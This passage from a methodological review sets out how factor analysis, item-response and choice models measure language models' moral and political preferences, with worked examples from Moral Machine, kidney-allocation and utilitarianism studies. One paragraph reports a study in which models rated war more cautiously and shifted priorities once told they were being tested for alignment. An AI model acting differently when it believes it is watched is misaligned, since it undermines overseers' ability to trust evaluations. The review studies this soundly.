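(0.5 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02,

so readiness to agree explains nearly all of it. But if a fifth of the variance in the measure of readiness is noise, its correlations with the items fall to 0.63, and the adjusted correlation is 0.18. Across many items, correlations of this size could still look like a weak moral factor.

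Adjusting for capability or social desirability can also remove moral differences between models. A more capable model may notice a victim whom a weaker model overlooks, and the same ability would improve both its moral judgements and its benchmark scores. Helping strangers is socially desirable partly because people think it is right. A factor that disappears after adjustment may therefore still have been partly moral.

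For this reason, experiments that change the content of a dilemma are more convincing than adjustment alone. If a factor represents concern for welfare, models that score high on it should respond more strongly than others when the researcher raises the number of deaths from one to five. Their scores should make no difference when the researcher changes only the grammar.

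## Item-response models for yes-or-no and graded moral answers

Many moral questions have only two possible answers, and ordinary factor analysis can find too many factors in such data. Suppose a language model approves of pushing someone off the footbridge if this saves at least a certain number of lives, and models differ only in that number. A researcher asks about saving two, three, 1,000 and 2,000 people. The same 10% of models approve in the first two cases, and the same 90% approve in the last two. The two small-number items correlate perfectly, as do the two large-number items. But a small-number item and a large-number item correlate at only 0.11, the highest value possible for items with these approval rates. The correlation matrix has two eigenvalues above one (2.2 and 1.8), so the researcher could report two factors even though the models differ in only one number.

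Psychologists use the term "difficulty factors" for factors that group items by how many respondents say yes. Skewed ratings can also produce such factors, for example when nearly every model gives an act the top score. Item response theory avoids them by modelling the probability of each answer.

### The two-parameter model

The most common version for yes-or-no items is the two-parameter logistic model:

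P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's position on an unobserved dimension, such as willingness to accept killing one person to save more. A respondent at position b has a 50% chance of saying yes, and the parameter a measures how steeply that chance rises around b. The theory comes from educational testing, so b is called the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, although moral items have no agreed correct answer.

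With two language models and two items, the probabilities of approval might be:

| Language model | Pulling the switch (a = 1, b = −1) | Pushing the stranger (a = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A (θ = −1) | 50% | 2% |
| B (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% |

A researcher can also infer a model's position from its answers. If a third model approves of both acts, its answers are 49 times as probable at B's position as at A's (0.440 against 0.009). If it approves only of the switch, the probabilities are 0.44 at B's position and 0.49 at A's, so the answers hardly distinguish the two. In a real study, researchers must estimate the positions and the item parameters together.

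*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a version of the item-response model that handles probabilities as well as binary responses, so it would suit first-token probabilities.

### Graded answers and several dimensions

For ratings, the graded-response model gives each item several thresholds:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The probability of a rating of exactly k is the probability of at least k minus the probability of at least k + 1. Suppose an item on a scale from 0 to 4 has a discrimination of 1 and thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 1. A respondent at θ = 0 has a 73% chance of giving at least a 3 and a 27% chance of giving a 4, so the chance of a 3 is 46%. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the model doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 0 to 1.

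This flexibility requires more data. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HarmBench safety benchmark, points out that researchers have to estimate every threshold from the same small pool of language models. Kirgis's 116 vignettes would need 580 item parameters, estimated from 21 models.

A multidimensional model adds more positions:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

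In a multidimensional item-response model, approval of a lie that saves a life might depend on both concern for welfare (θ₁) and tolerance of lying (θ₂). The intercept d sets how readily respondents say yes overall. The bifactor structure is a special case of this model.

### The link with factor analysis

Replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, gives the normal-ogive model, which is equivalent to a factor analysis of answers cut into two categories. Suppose each respondent has an unobserved, continuous degree of approval,

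y* = λθ + e,

where θ and y* have a variance of 1 and e is normal noise with variance 1 − λ². The respondent says yes if y* exceeds a threshold τ. The probability of a yes is then

P(yes) = Φ((λθ − τ) / √(1 − λ²)),

which is a normal-ogive model with a = λ/√(1 − λ²) and b = τ/λ. A loading of 0.8, for instance, corresponds to a discrimination of 1.33, or about 2.3 on the logistic scale.

So factor analysis can work on binary answers if the researcher uses tetrachoric correlations, which are correlations between the unobserved y* values. In the footbridge example these all equal 1, and one factor is enough. But the estimates are unreliable with only a few dozen respondents, because often one of the four possible combinations of answers to a pair of items never occurs, and the usual estimate then goes to 1 or −1.

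### Local independence

An item-response model assumes that respondents' positions explain every association between items. Among respondents with the same θ, the answers should be independent:

P(yes to both | θ) = P(yes to item 1 | θ) × P(yes to item 2 | θ)

Suppose a researcher fits one dimension, willingness to sacrifice one person for many, to a test that includes two items about lying. Among models at the same position on that dimension, half approve of each lie with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Each lie then gets 50% approval, but 34% of models approve of both, where independence would give 25%. The two answers still have a correlation of 0.36 after accounting for the fitted dimension.

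Correlations between answers that remain after accounting for the fitted dimension are the usual sign of a second dimension. One correlated pair is weak evidence, because answers to two nearly identical questions will also remain correlated. A pattern of such correlations across many differently worded items about lying would be more convincing.

Developers can also create such patterns. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tests for differential item functioning, meaning that models from one group are more or less likely to pass an item than similarly able models from another. If one company's models approve of a set of lies more often than their positions on the first dimension predict, the second dimension may reflect that company's training.

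### What the researcher has to fix

The answers alone don't determine the parameters. Doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every θ and b. Researchers therefore fix the scale and the origin, usually by giving θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The sign is also arbitrary, since reversing the signs of every θ, a and b leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher gives each parameter a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) notes that models of voting usually have standard normal priors. These are symmetric around zero, so the distribution after including the data has two mirror-image peaks, and averaging over both would put every respondent at zero.

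One solution is to anchor known respondents. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed language models and US Supreme Court justices on one line, with the conservative Antonin Scalia on the positive side and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative. Their separate two-dimensional analysis of Congress shows how easily signs cause confusion. They associate the positive end of the second dimension with conservative views on civil rights, yet they describe most language models as both liberal and well above the Republicans, so one of these descriptions must have the direction wrong.

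With two uncorrelated dimensions, the rotation is also arbitrary, as in factor analysis. Researchers can fix the rotation by requiring one item to depend only on the first dimension. This choice does not affect whether one dimension is enough.

### Models that reject both extremes

All the models so far are monotone, meaning that as θ rises, the chance of a yes either always rises or always falls. That makes sense for "it is right to push one person to save five" but less sense for "lying is wrong except to save a life". A language model that condemns all lies will reject the second statement, and so will one that sees nothing wrong with white lies.

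Unfolding models allow for this by making agreement most likely when the respondent is close to the statement. A simple version is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(a((θ − δ)² − w²))),

where δ is the statement's position and w is the distance at which agreement falls to 50%.

Suppose five statements about sacrificing one person to save many range from very strict to very permissive, and each of five language models agrees with the statement that matches its own view and with the statements next to it.

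| Language model | 1 (strictest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most permissive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One dimension produced every answer, but a principal component analysis gives a first component with 67% of the variance and a second with 24%. The second has an eigenvalue of 1.2 and contrasts the middle statement with the two extremes, so it could be mistaken for a dimension of moral moderation. Plotting the models on the two components would reveal the problem, because they form an arch in which the moderate model C scores highest on the second component and A and E score lowest.

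Psychologists also call unfolding models ideal-point models. Confusingly, political scientists use that name for models that are usually monotone. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, set out the standard derivation. A legislator at θ compares the position of a yes vote, ζ, with that of a no vote, ψ, and loses utility with the square of the distance. The difference in utility is

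−(θ − ζ)² + (θ − ψ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)θ + ψ² − ζ²

The θ² terms cancel, leaving an expression that is linear in θ, so with normal noise the result is the normal-ogive model. The derivation therefore suits a choice between two known options better than agreement with a single statement.

Monotone models can badly misrank legislators when both extremes vote together. Seo and colleagues report that a standard method ranked the progressive Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats, because she sometimes joined Republicans in voting against bills that she thought didn't go far enough. They treat such votes as protests and add a correction to individual votes, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) instead lets the probability of a yes rise and then fall, and reports a substantially better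 fit to Supreme Court votes than traditional models achieve. For moral statements, it would be useful to compare a model with one unfolding dimension to a model with two monotone ones. Comparing one unfolding dimension with two would be harder, since the paper says that all the unfolding models its researchers knew of were one-dimensional.

### Studies of political and moral answers

Item-response analyses of language models' moral answers seem to be rare. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cites one, in which Ebara and colleagues validated a set of medical-ethics questions. In a study of people, *Scruples* (2020) fitted models with different numbers of traits to 1,000 annotators' answers to 20 moral dilemmas, and found that the models had limited power to explain the answers. Most of the detailed evidence on language models is about politics.

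Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used 105 statements and six language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative fine-tuned version of each. They collected 105 open-ended responses to each statement from every model, and another language model classified each response as a refusal or one of four levels of agreement. A two-parameter model then described refusals, and a generalised partial credit model, a relative of the graded-response model, described the remaining answers. (Their printed formulas have a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus, presumably a misprint.)

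Separating refusals from opinions was a good decision, because counting refusals as neutral answers would have made avoidance look like moderation. The liberal version of GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 0.4% of the time. The original did so 93% of the time, which left about eight answers per run of 105. The conclusion that the original models are ideologically balanced is therefore less secure for GPT-3.5.

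The study by Wachter and colleagues can't show that ideology has one dimension, because they wrote items for both economic and social conservatism but fitted a single ideology score. Four of their six models had also been trained to differ politically from left to right, which made a strong single dimension likely. Their 630 rows of data met their rule of at least five per item but came from only those six models.

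Aldahoul and colleagues used many more models, all at a temperature of zero. Their court analysis covered 40 language models, 16 justices and 1,749 cases, and placed every model to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. The models with the most liberal positions were small. One was Llama 3.2 1B, the only model whose answers changed a lot when the researchers shuffled the order of the options, so its position may be a poor measure of its ideology. 305 of the cases had no recorded votes by individual justices, so those items' parameters could be estimated only from the language models' answers.

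A one-dimensional item-response model assigns every respondent a position even if the dimension explains few of their answers. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the typical language model sided with the two groups of justices almost equally often, about 55% to 45%. The order of the models also changed with the type of question. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills in Congress and Phi 3.5 MoE among the most liberal, but their positions were reversed on survey questions about policy. This counts against a single political dimension that covers all three kinds of question, though the prompts also assigned different roles (legislator, justice or voter).

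The survey analysis fitted a two-parameter model to 46 questions and used the precision of each respondent's estimated position as a measure of inconsistency. This precision doesn't measure inconsistency, because in a two-parameter model a respondent's answers affect the estimate and its standard error only through the total discrimination of the items answered yes. Two respondents who answer every question and get the same position therefore have the same standard error, however erratic one of them is. Person-fit statistics, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses to detect changes in behaviour, are better suited to measuring inconsistency because they compare a respondent's answers with the model's predictions.

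Some studies of values don't use item-response models. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had 44 language models rate how similar responses were to their own thoughts, then averaged each model's ratings for each value and subtracted that model's average over all items. This removes a general tendency to give high ratings, but it would also remove a real general factor, so the adjusted scores can't be used to test for one.

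### Comparing structures on capability benchmarks

The most thorough comparison of structures uses capability items, which have correct answers. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They repeatedly drew subsets of items, fitted six structures and predicted held-out answers. The AUC below is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

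| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor above the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure has the best RMSEA but predicts much worse than the plain bifactor model, which Hardy and colleagues prefer. Prediction alone wouldn't justify that preference, because a model with uncorrelated factors predicts equally well, but it fits the correlations worst because it allows no relationship between benchmarks. A model with one general factor is only slightly worse than the bifactor model on both measures.

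Hardy and colleagues also assigned items to benchmarks at random and found that flexible structures could still fit well, so some of the good fit of such structures does not come from the benchmarks' content. Items remained associated under all six structures, so none fully satisfied local independence. They also caution that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data.

These results don't show how many dimensions moral answers have. The general factor here rises strongly with model size, and there is no reason to expect a preference for honesty over welfare to do the same. But the procedure would also work for moral answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applies a similar procedure to safety items. It fits models with one to ten dimensions and compares their predictions on five random splits, each with 20% of the responses held out. If extra dimensions improved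 prediction, researchers would still have to work out what they represent.

### A few dozen models and hundreds of items

Studies of moral answers rarely have thousands of models. Suppose an item has a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Even if a researcher knew the exact positions of 24 independent models drawn from a standard normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated discrimination would be about 0.54. A 95% interval would then run from roughly 0, which would make the item irrelevant to the dimension, to 2, which is twice the true value. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 700 models. Adding items helps to locate the models, but it doesn't make the estimates of any one item's parameters much more precise.

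Related models make this worse. If the 24 models come from six families of four, and models within a family correlate at 0.5, all 24 together provide about as much information as ten independent models. Even the leaderboard data have this problem, because many entries are modified versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and add effects for the contributors who submitted the models.

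Bayesian priors can help with some of these problems. If all 24 models reject an act, the likelihood keeps rising as the item's difficulty goes to infinity, but a prior keeps the estimate finite. Priors also pull noisy estimates towards plausible values. With a standard normal prior, an estimated discrimination of 1 from the 24 models would shrink to about 0.78. A hierarchical prior can let models in a family share a common effect, so that the analysis doesn't treat them as independent.

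A prior can't supply information that the answers lack. If every model rejects an item, the answers contain almost no information about its discrimination, so the estimate will mostly reflect the prior. If the data can't distinguish one dimension from two, the conclusion will also depend on the priors, and a researcher should check whether it holds under reasonable changes to them.

Adding human respondents can make the item parameters precise, as in the survey analysis by Aldahoul and colleagues, which combined 41 language models with 60,000 voters. But the voters then almost entirely determine the dimension, so such an analysis can place language models on the line that best separates people, even if the models differ from one another in quite different ways.

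## Choice models that set welfare against other attributes

Factor analysis and item-response models describe how respondents differ, so they require answers from many language models. A choice model can describe a single language model, because it estimates how much each attribute of an option affects the language model's choices. Researchers can include welfare as one attribute among several and test whether the others affect those choices.

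### The conditional logit model

The usual choice model rests on random utility theory. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which cites the economist Daniel McFadden, the theory assumes that each option has an unobserved utility that depends on its attributes, and that people choose the option with the highest utility. The utility of option j is

Uⱼ = β₁xⱼ₁ + β₂xⱼ₂ + … + εⱼ

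The x terms are the option's attributes and the β terms are their weights. The last term, ε, is noise, which covers everything else that affects the choice. If the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β₁(xA₁ − xB₁) + β₂(xA₂ − xB₂) + …]))

The conditional logit model uses only the differences between options, so an attribute they share has no effect on the predicted choice. To estimate the weight on direct harm, a researcher therefore needs dilemmas in which only one option involves direct harm.

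Suppose x₁ is total welfare. The welfare-only model is then the same formula with a restriction:

β₂ = β₃ = … = 0

A language model that satisfies this restriction can still make mistakes, because its choices remain noisy. But it should choose the better outcome equally often in any two dilemmas that have the same difference in welfare between their options, however else the dilemmas differ.

The number of weights in a choice model depends on how researchers describe the outcomes, so it is not a finding about moral judgement. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, fitted 24 weights to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries because the researchers described each outcome with 24 features. Learning how many of these features matter requires comparing the full model with restricted versions on the same choices.

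### An example with 400 choices

Suppose a language model makes 400 choices between saving five people and saving one. In 200 of them, saving the five requires directly harming the one, and in the other 200 it doesn't. The model saves the five in 180 of the cases without direct harm and in 120 of the cases with it.

The lives at stake are the same in every case, so the welfare-only model allows only one rate of saving the larger group. The best-fitting rate is 300/400, or 75%, and the log-likelihood is

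300 ln 0.75 + 100 ln 0.25 = −224.9

Adding an attribute for direct harm allows two rates, 90% and 60%:

180 ln 0.9 + 20 ln 0.1 + 120 ln 0.6 + 80 ln 0.4 = −199.6

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, or 50.6. If the restriction were true, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, because the larger model has one extra weight. It would exceed 3.84 in 5% of samples and 50.6 in about one in a trillion.

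The two rates also give the weights. The log odds of saving the larger group are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 without direct harm and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 with it, so the weight on direct harm is −1.79. If utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, the four net lives are worth 0.55 each, and direct harm offsets about 3.3 of them. These data can't test that assumption, because every choice involves the same numbers of lives. The 2.20 would also include any general preference for acting.

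The test treats the 400 choices as independent. Suppose the researcher wrote only 40 dilemmas and asked each one ten times, and the language model gave the same answer each time it saw a given dilemma. The evidence is then 18 out of 20 dilemmas against 12 out of 20, and the statistic falls to 5.1, which is still significant at the 5% level but no longer overwhelming.

### Marginal effects

Moral Machine studies usually report a different quantity, the average marginal component effect. This is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one of its attributes changes and the others stay the same. In the example, adding direct harm lowers the probability of saving the larger group from 90% to 60%, so the effect is −0.30. If the researcher randomises the attributes, the effect is a difference between two averages and requires no assumption about the form of utility.

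However, a marginal effect, unlike a utility weight, depends on the options' other attributes. With the weights from the example, direct harm lowers the probability of choosing an option from 50% to 14% if both groups are the same size. If the option saves ten more lives than the alternative, direct harm lowers the probability only from 99.6% to 97.6%. The weight on direct harm is −1.79 in both cases, but the marginal effect is −0.36 in the first and −0.02 in the second. Two studies of the same language model could therefore report very different effects only because one used larger groups.

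An attribute can also influence every choice and still have an average marginal effect of zero, if it makes an option more attractive in half of the dilemmas and less attractive in the other half.

### Temperature and the scale of the weights

A separate problem is that the data determine the logit weights only relative to the amount of noise. The choice formula has the same form as the softmax, and dividing every utility by the sampling temperature also divides every weight by it. The table shows how the language model from the example would behave if temperature acted on its utilities this way.

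| Temperature | Weight per life | Weight on direct harm | Lives cancelled by direct harm | Larger group saved without harm | Larger group saved with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.20 | −7.17 | 3.3 | 99.98% | 83.5% |
| 1 | 0.55 | −1.79 | 3.3 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | −0.90 | 3.3 | 75% | 55% |

The weight on direct harm is eight times as large in the first row as in the last, but the language model makes the same trade-off in all three. Researchers should therefore compare language models by the ratio of two weights, such as the number of lives that cancel out direct harm. Running every model at a temperature of 1 doesn't make the weights themselves comparable, because models also differ in how decisively they answer at that setting. Marginal effects aren't comparable either, since the effect here is −0.16 in the first row, −0.30 in the second and −0.20 in the third.

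A similar problem arises with ratings. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 recent language models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five attributes, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, could each be low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, and again with an added sentence saying it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 and narrowed the range of ratings, so the raw effect of every attribute shrank.

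Chupilkin divided each language model's ratings by their standard deviation in each condition to separate a change of scale from a change of priorities. Adding the sentence reduced the effect of a high probability of success from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations, while the effect of many civilian victims was 0.81 before and 0.88 after. This adjustment is imperfect because the standard deviation includes variation that the attributes don't explain. The five effects account for about 63% of the variance without the sentence and 38% with it, and this drop by itself would make the effects look smaller. But the ratio of the two effects doesn't depend on the standard deviation, and it fell from 1.4 to 0.9. A change of scale alone would have left the ratio the same, so the priorities changed.

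### Moral Machine experiments

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) report the largest set of estimates in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They gave each of 52 language models between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Six primary attributes describe the groups: species, social status, gender, age, fitness and number. Three others describe the situation: whether the car swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are obeying the law.

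Many of the language models had marginal effects above 0.5 for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. For GPT-4, both effects were above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. GPT-4 also favoured women (0.4), law-abiding pedestrians (0.6) and pedestrians over passengers (0.5), all more strongly than people did. Taken at face value, these results contradict a welfare-only model that counts every human life equally, because gender and legality would have no effect in it.

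Some of these preferences may not be real. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, examined an earlier study by Takemoto. The larger comparison had followed that study's method and included its results for four language models. Oh and Demberg changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B then chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer. A language model that ignores the content should have marginal effects near zero, but the analysis still showed strong preferences, nearly the reverse of those with the original labels.

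The cause was the program that generated the scenarios. In Takemoto's design, "Case 1" spared the larger group in 75% of the scenarios that varied group size (6,256 of 8,342). A language model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour larger groups, with a marginal effect of 0.50. It would also seem to favour the elderly, with an effect of −0.51 on an attribute where positive values mean sparing the young. The car always swerved in the same one of the two cases, so a preference for one position would look like a preference for swerving or for staying on course.

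Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each attribute value was equally likely to appear in either case. Many attributes now had almost no effect on the choices of two versions of OLMo, a small open model. One version had chosen "Case 2" 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had clear preferences on several attributes, but these often differed from those in the original study.

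They then posed the balanced scenarios to four open-weight models in 16 formats that differed in minor ways, such as swapped labels or different separators.

| Language model | Average share of answers changed, "Case" labels | Average share changed, letter labels | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
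| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas is too strong for Llama 3.1 70B. Giving the same answer 16 times is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer 88% of the time, independently in each format, would meet it for only about 13% of scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B was also most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, as one would expect if these attributes had the largest weights.

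A choice model can account for a preference for one position by adding a constant to the utility of the first option. Such a preference makes the effects of the attributes look weaker in a balanced design but doesn't create false ones. If the design is unbalanced, a researcher who leaves out the constant will mistake the preference for an effect of whichever attributes tend to appear first.

Even with a balanced design, Oh and Demberg's experiment can weigh the number of lives directly against only three other attributes: swerving, legality and being a passenger. The published counts for the six primary attributes add up to exactly 50,000, the number of scenarios, so each scenario apparently varied only one of the six. No scenario therefore offers a choice between saving two elderly people and saving one child. The experiment can show that a language model responds to both number and age,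 but not how many additional lives would outweigh a difference in age.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) extended the approach to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and measured the distance between each one's nine marginal effects and those of people. This distance was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size, and size accounted for half of its variance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

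A language model's distance from people is weak evidence of how many attributes it weighs. Based on the human effects that bin Ahmad and Takemoto quote for eight of the nine attributes, a language model that chose at random would be about 1.1 away from people, and one that always saved the larger group and ignored everything else would be about 1.0 away. The two would look almost equally misaligned, although the first has no preferences and the second fits the welfare-only model perfectly. Larger models could also be closer to people partly because they answer less randomly, with no change in their trade-offs.

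### When one attribute always wins

Choices between patients who need the same kidney set attributes against one another more directly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people in several such experiments. One used eight patient profiles, which combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The researchers asked 289 people about all 28 possible pairs of profiles and ran each language model 30 times.

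Language models and people agreed on the top two and bottom two profiles, but often ranked the others differently. People usually cared more about age than about drinking, but sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other attributes, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who rarely drank.

Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a lexicographic ordering, in which a less important attribute matters only when the more important ones are tied, as with letters in a dictionary. The DeepSeek models apparently use the other attributes to break ties in age. If they used only age, the four young profiles would tie, which wouldn't explain why the models agree with people about the top two.

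A weighted sum can reproduce such an ordering when each attribute has only two values. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, age outweighs drinking and health combined, so the younger patient always ranks higher. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the other two attributes can jointly outweigh age. The two sets of weights make different predictions for only one of the 28 pairs, which sets a young heavy drinker with cancer against an old, healthy patient who rarely drinks. The evidence that nothing can outweigh age therefore depends on that pair.

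Perfectly consistent choices also make weights hard to estimate. If a language model chooses the younger patient every time, no finite weight on age fits best, just as no finite difficulty fits best for an item that every model rejects. The data then give only inequalities, such as that age outweighs drinking and health combined. Researchers can tighten these bounds by narrowing the age gap, for instance to 30 versus 35. As the gap shrinks, a language model that follows a weighted sum should eventually switch to the older patient who rarely drinks, while a strictly lexicographic one never will.

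In another of their experiments, language models could flip a coin to choose between patients. They hardly ever did, although people often did. A model that weighs only welfare should be indifferent between patients who would benefit equally, but it can be indifferent and still name one, so rejecting the coin isn't evidence that it weighs anything else. A better test is whether the model keeps choosing the same patient when the researcher swaps the order in which the patients are listed.

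### Whether moral acts add up

The conditional logit model assumes that attributes contribute to utility separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* They asked ten language models which of two people was morally better, first describing each person by one act and then by two. The 29,134 choices covered 229 single acts and 160 pairs of acts.

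They summarised the choices with Elo ratings, which come from chess and are closely related to the logit model. A person with a lead of d points should be preferred with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If moral judgements are additive, the rating of a person with two acts should depend only on the sum of the two acts' ratings. On average across the language models, this sum explained 73% of the variance in the two-act ratings. Zhang and colleagues note that many rules other than addition would also produce a strong relationship, because any rule in which both acts count will rate people with two good acts above people with two bad ones.

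They therefore compared people whose two acts had nearly the same total rating. Some had done one extremely virtuous act and one minor wrong, while others had done two mildly virtuous acts. All ten language models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. Under the formula, a 35-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of comparisons, so the departure from a simple sum is consistent but small.

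It could be smaller still if the ratings of single acts are slightly inaccurate. Every act started at 1,000 points and took part in about 15 comparisons per language model, which may have been too few for the most extreme acts to reach their proper ratings. Their sums would then be too close to the middle, and extreme virtues would appear to gain value in combination.

Zhang and colleagues also found that two-act ratings were compressed. A one-point increase in the sum went with an increase of only 0.86 points in the two-act rating, compared with 0.97 for a simulated judge that added the acts. But the simulated judge never made mistakes. If real language models answer less consistently when they have more text to compare, their ratings will move closer together even if they add the acts perfectly. Temperature causes the same confusion between noise and weights.

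If a choice model wrongly assumes that welfare is additive across lives, a researcher can conclude that a language model has a second value when it weighs only welfare. Suppose the language model gives each additional life slightly less weight than the one before. If the dilemmas with direct harm also involve larger groups, a choice model that is linear in lives will overestimate how attractive it is to save those groups, and its fitted weight on direct harm will offset the error. Varying group size independently of direct harm prevents this.

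### Both halves of utilitarianism

The Greatest Good Benchmark tests the welfare-only restriction with ratings instead of choices. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should endorse both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, because they give no separate weight to a rule against hurting innocent people. If a language model's ratings show agreement with one and disagreement with the other, the ratings depend on something besides total welfare.

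Marraffini and colleagues had the language models reason before rating each statement from 1 to 7, at a temperature of 0.5. They discarded five of the 30 averages because the ratings varied too much. Eleven of the remaining 14 averages for impartial beneficence were above the midpoint of 4, though one of these was only 4.01. All 11 averages for instrumental harm were below the midpoint. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the largest gap, with 5.82 for beneficence and 1.65 for harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below the midpoint on both, with 3.15 and 1.53, as did Claude 3 Opus, with 3.13 and 2.97. People scored 3.65 and 3.31.

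The researchers then gave nine of the models 90 new statements that experts in utilitarianism had helped to check, and the results were similar. Among the models whose original answers had been stable on both subscales, only Yi 6B scored above the midpoint on both, with 4.99 for beneficence and 4.13 for harm.

So none of the models clearly fits the profile of a welfare maximiser. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and agreement with a statement may not predict choices. Companies train language models to avoid endorsing violence, so a model might reject a statement about torture because of its wording. The benchmark also can't measure a trade-off, because its statements don't vary the number of people who benefit.

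### Hidden consequences

The most important objection to all these tests is that an attribute other than welfare may be a proxy for consequences left out of the dilemma. If bystanders push strangers off footbridges, people may stop trusting one another. Pushing might also fail to stop the trolley. A language model that refuses to push could be weighing only these possible consequences.

The objection is easy to state mathematically. Let W be the number of lives saved and let h be 1 if the option involves direct harm and 0 otherwise. Suppose each act of direct harm also has hidden costs equal to c lives. A language model that weighs only total welfare then has the utility

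β(W − ch) = βW − βch

A model with two attributes, one for lives and one for direct harm, fits the 400 choices exactly as well as a model with a rule against direct harm, and c is 3.3. No number of further choices of the same kind could distinguish the two models.

If researchers can add hidden welfare losses after seeing the choices, the welfare-only model can explain any pattern, so it can't be tested. They can avoid this by specifying how welfare is measured beforehand. The test is then whether that particular measure is enough to explain the choices. A defender of the welfare-only model can propose a different measure but has to test it on new choices.

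Whether a preference departs from welfare depends on how welfare is defined. Sparing a child over an elderly person departs from it if welfare means the number of lives, but not if it means years of life. Sparing women could also save years of life, because women live longer on average. But that difference is only a few years, while a child has many decades more to live than an elderly person, so if years of life explained both preferences, the weight on gender should be a small fraction of the weight on age. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto report marginal effects of about 0.1 for gender and 0.2 for age in the GPT-4o family. If a balanced design gave similar figures, years of life would not explain them.

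In the kidney experiments, people tended to favour patients with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may be considering the effects on the patient's family. If so, the number of dependents measures welfare, and a researcher who counts only the patient's benefit would wrongly treat it as a separate value.

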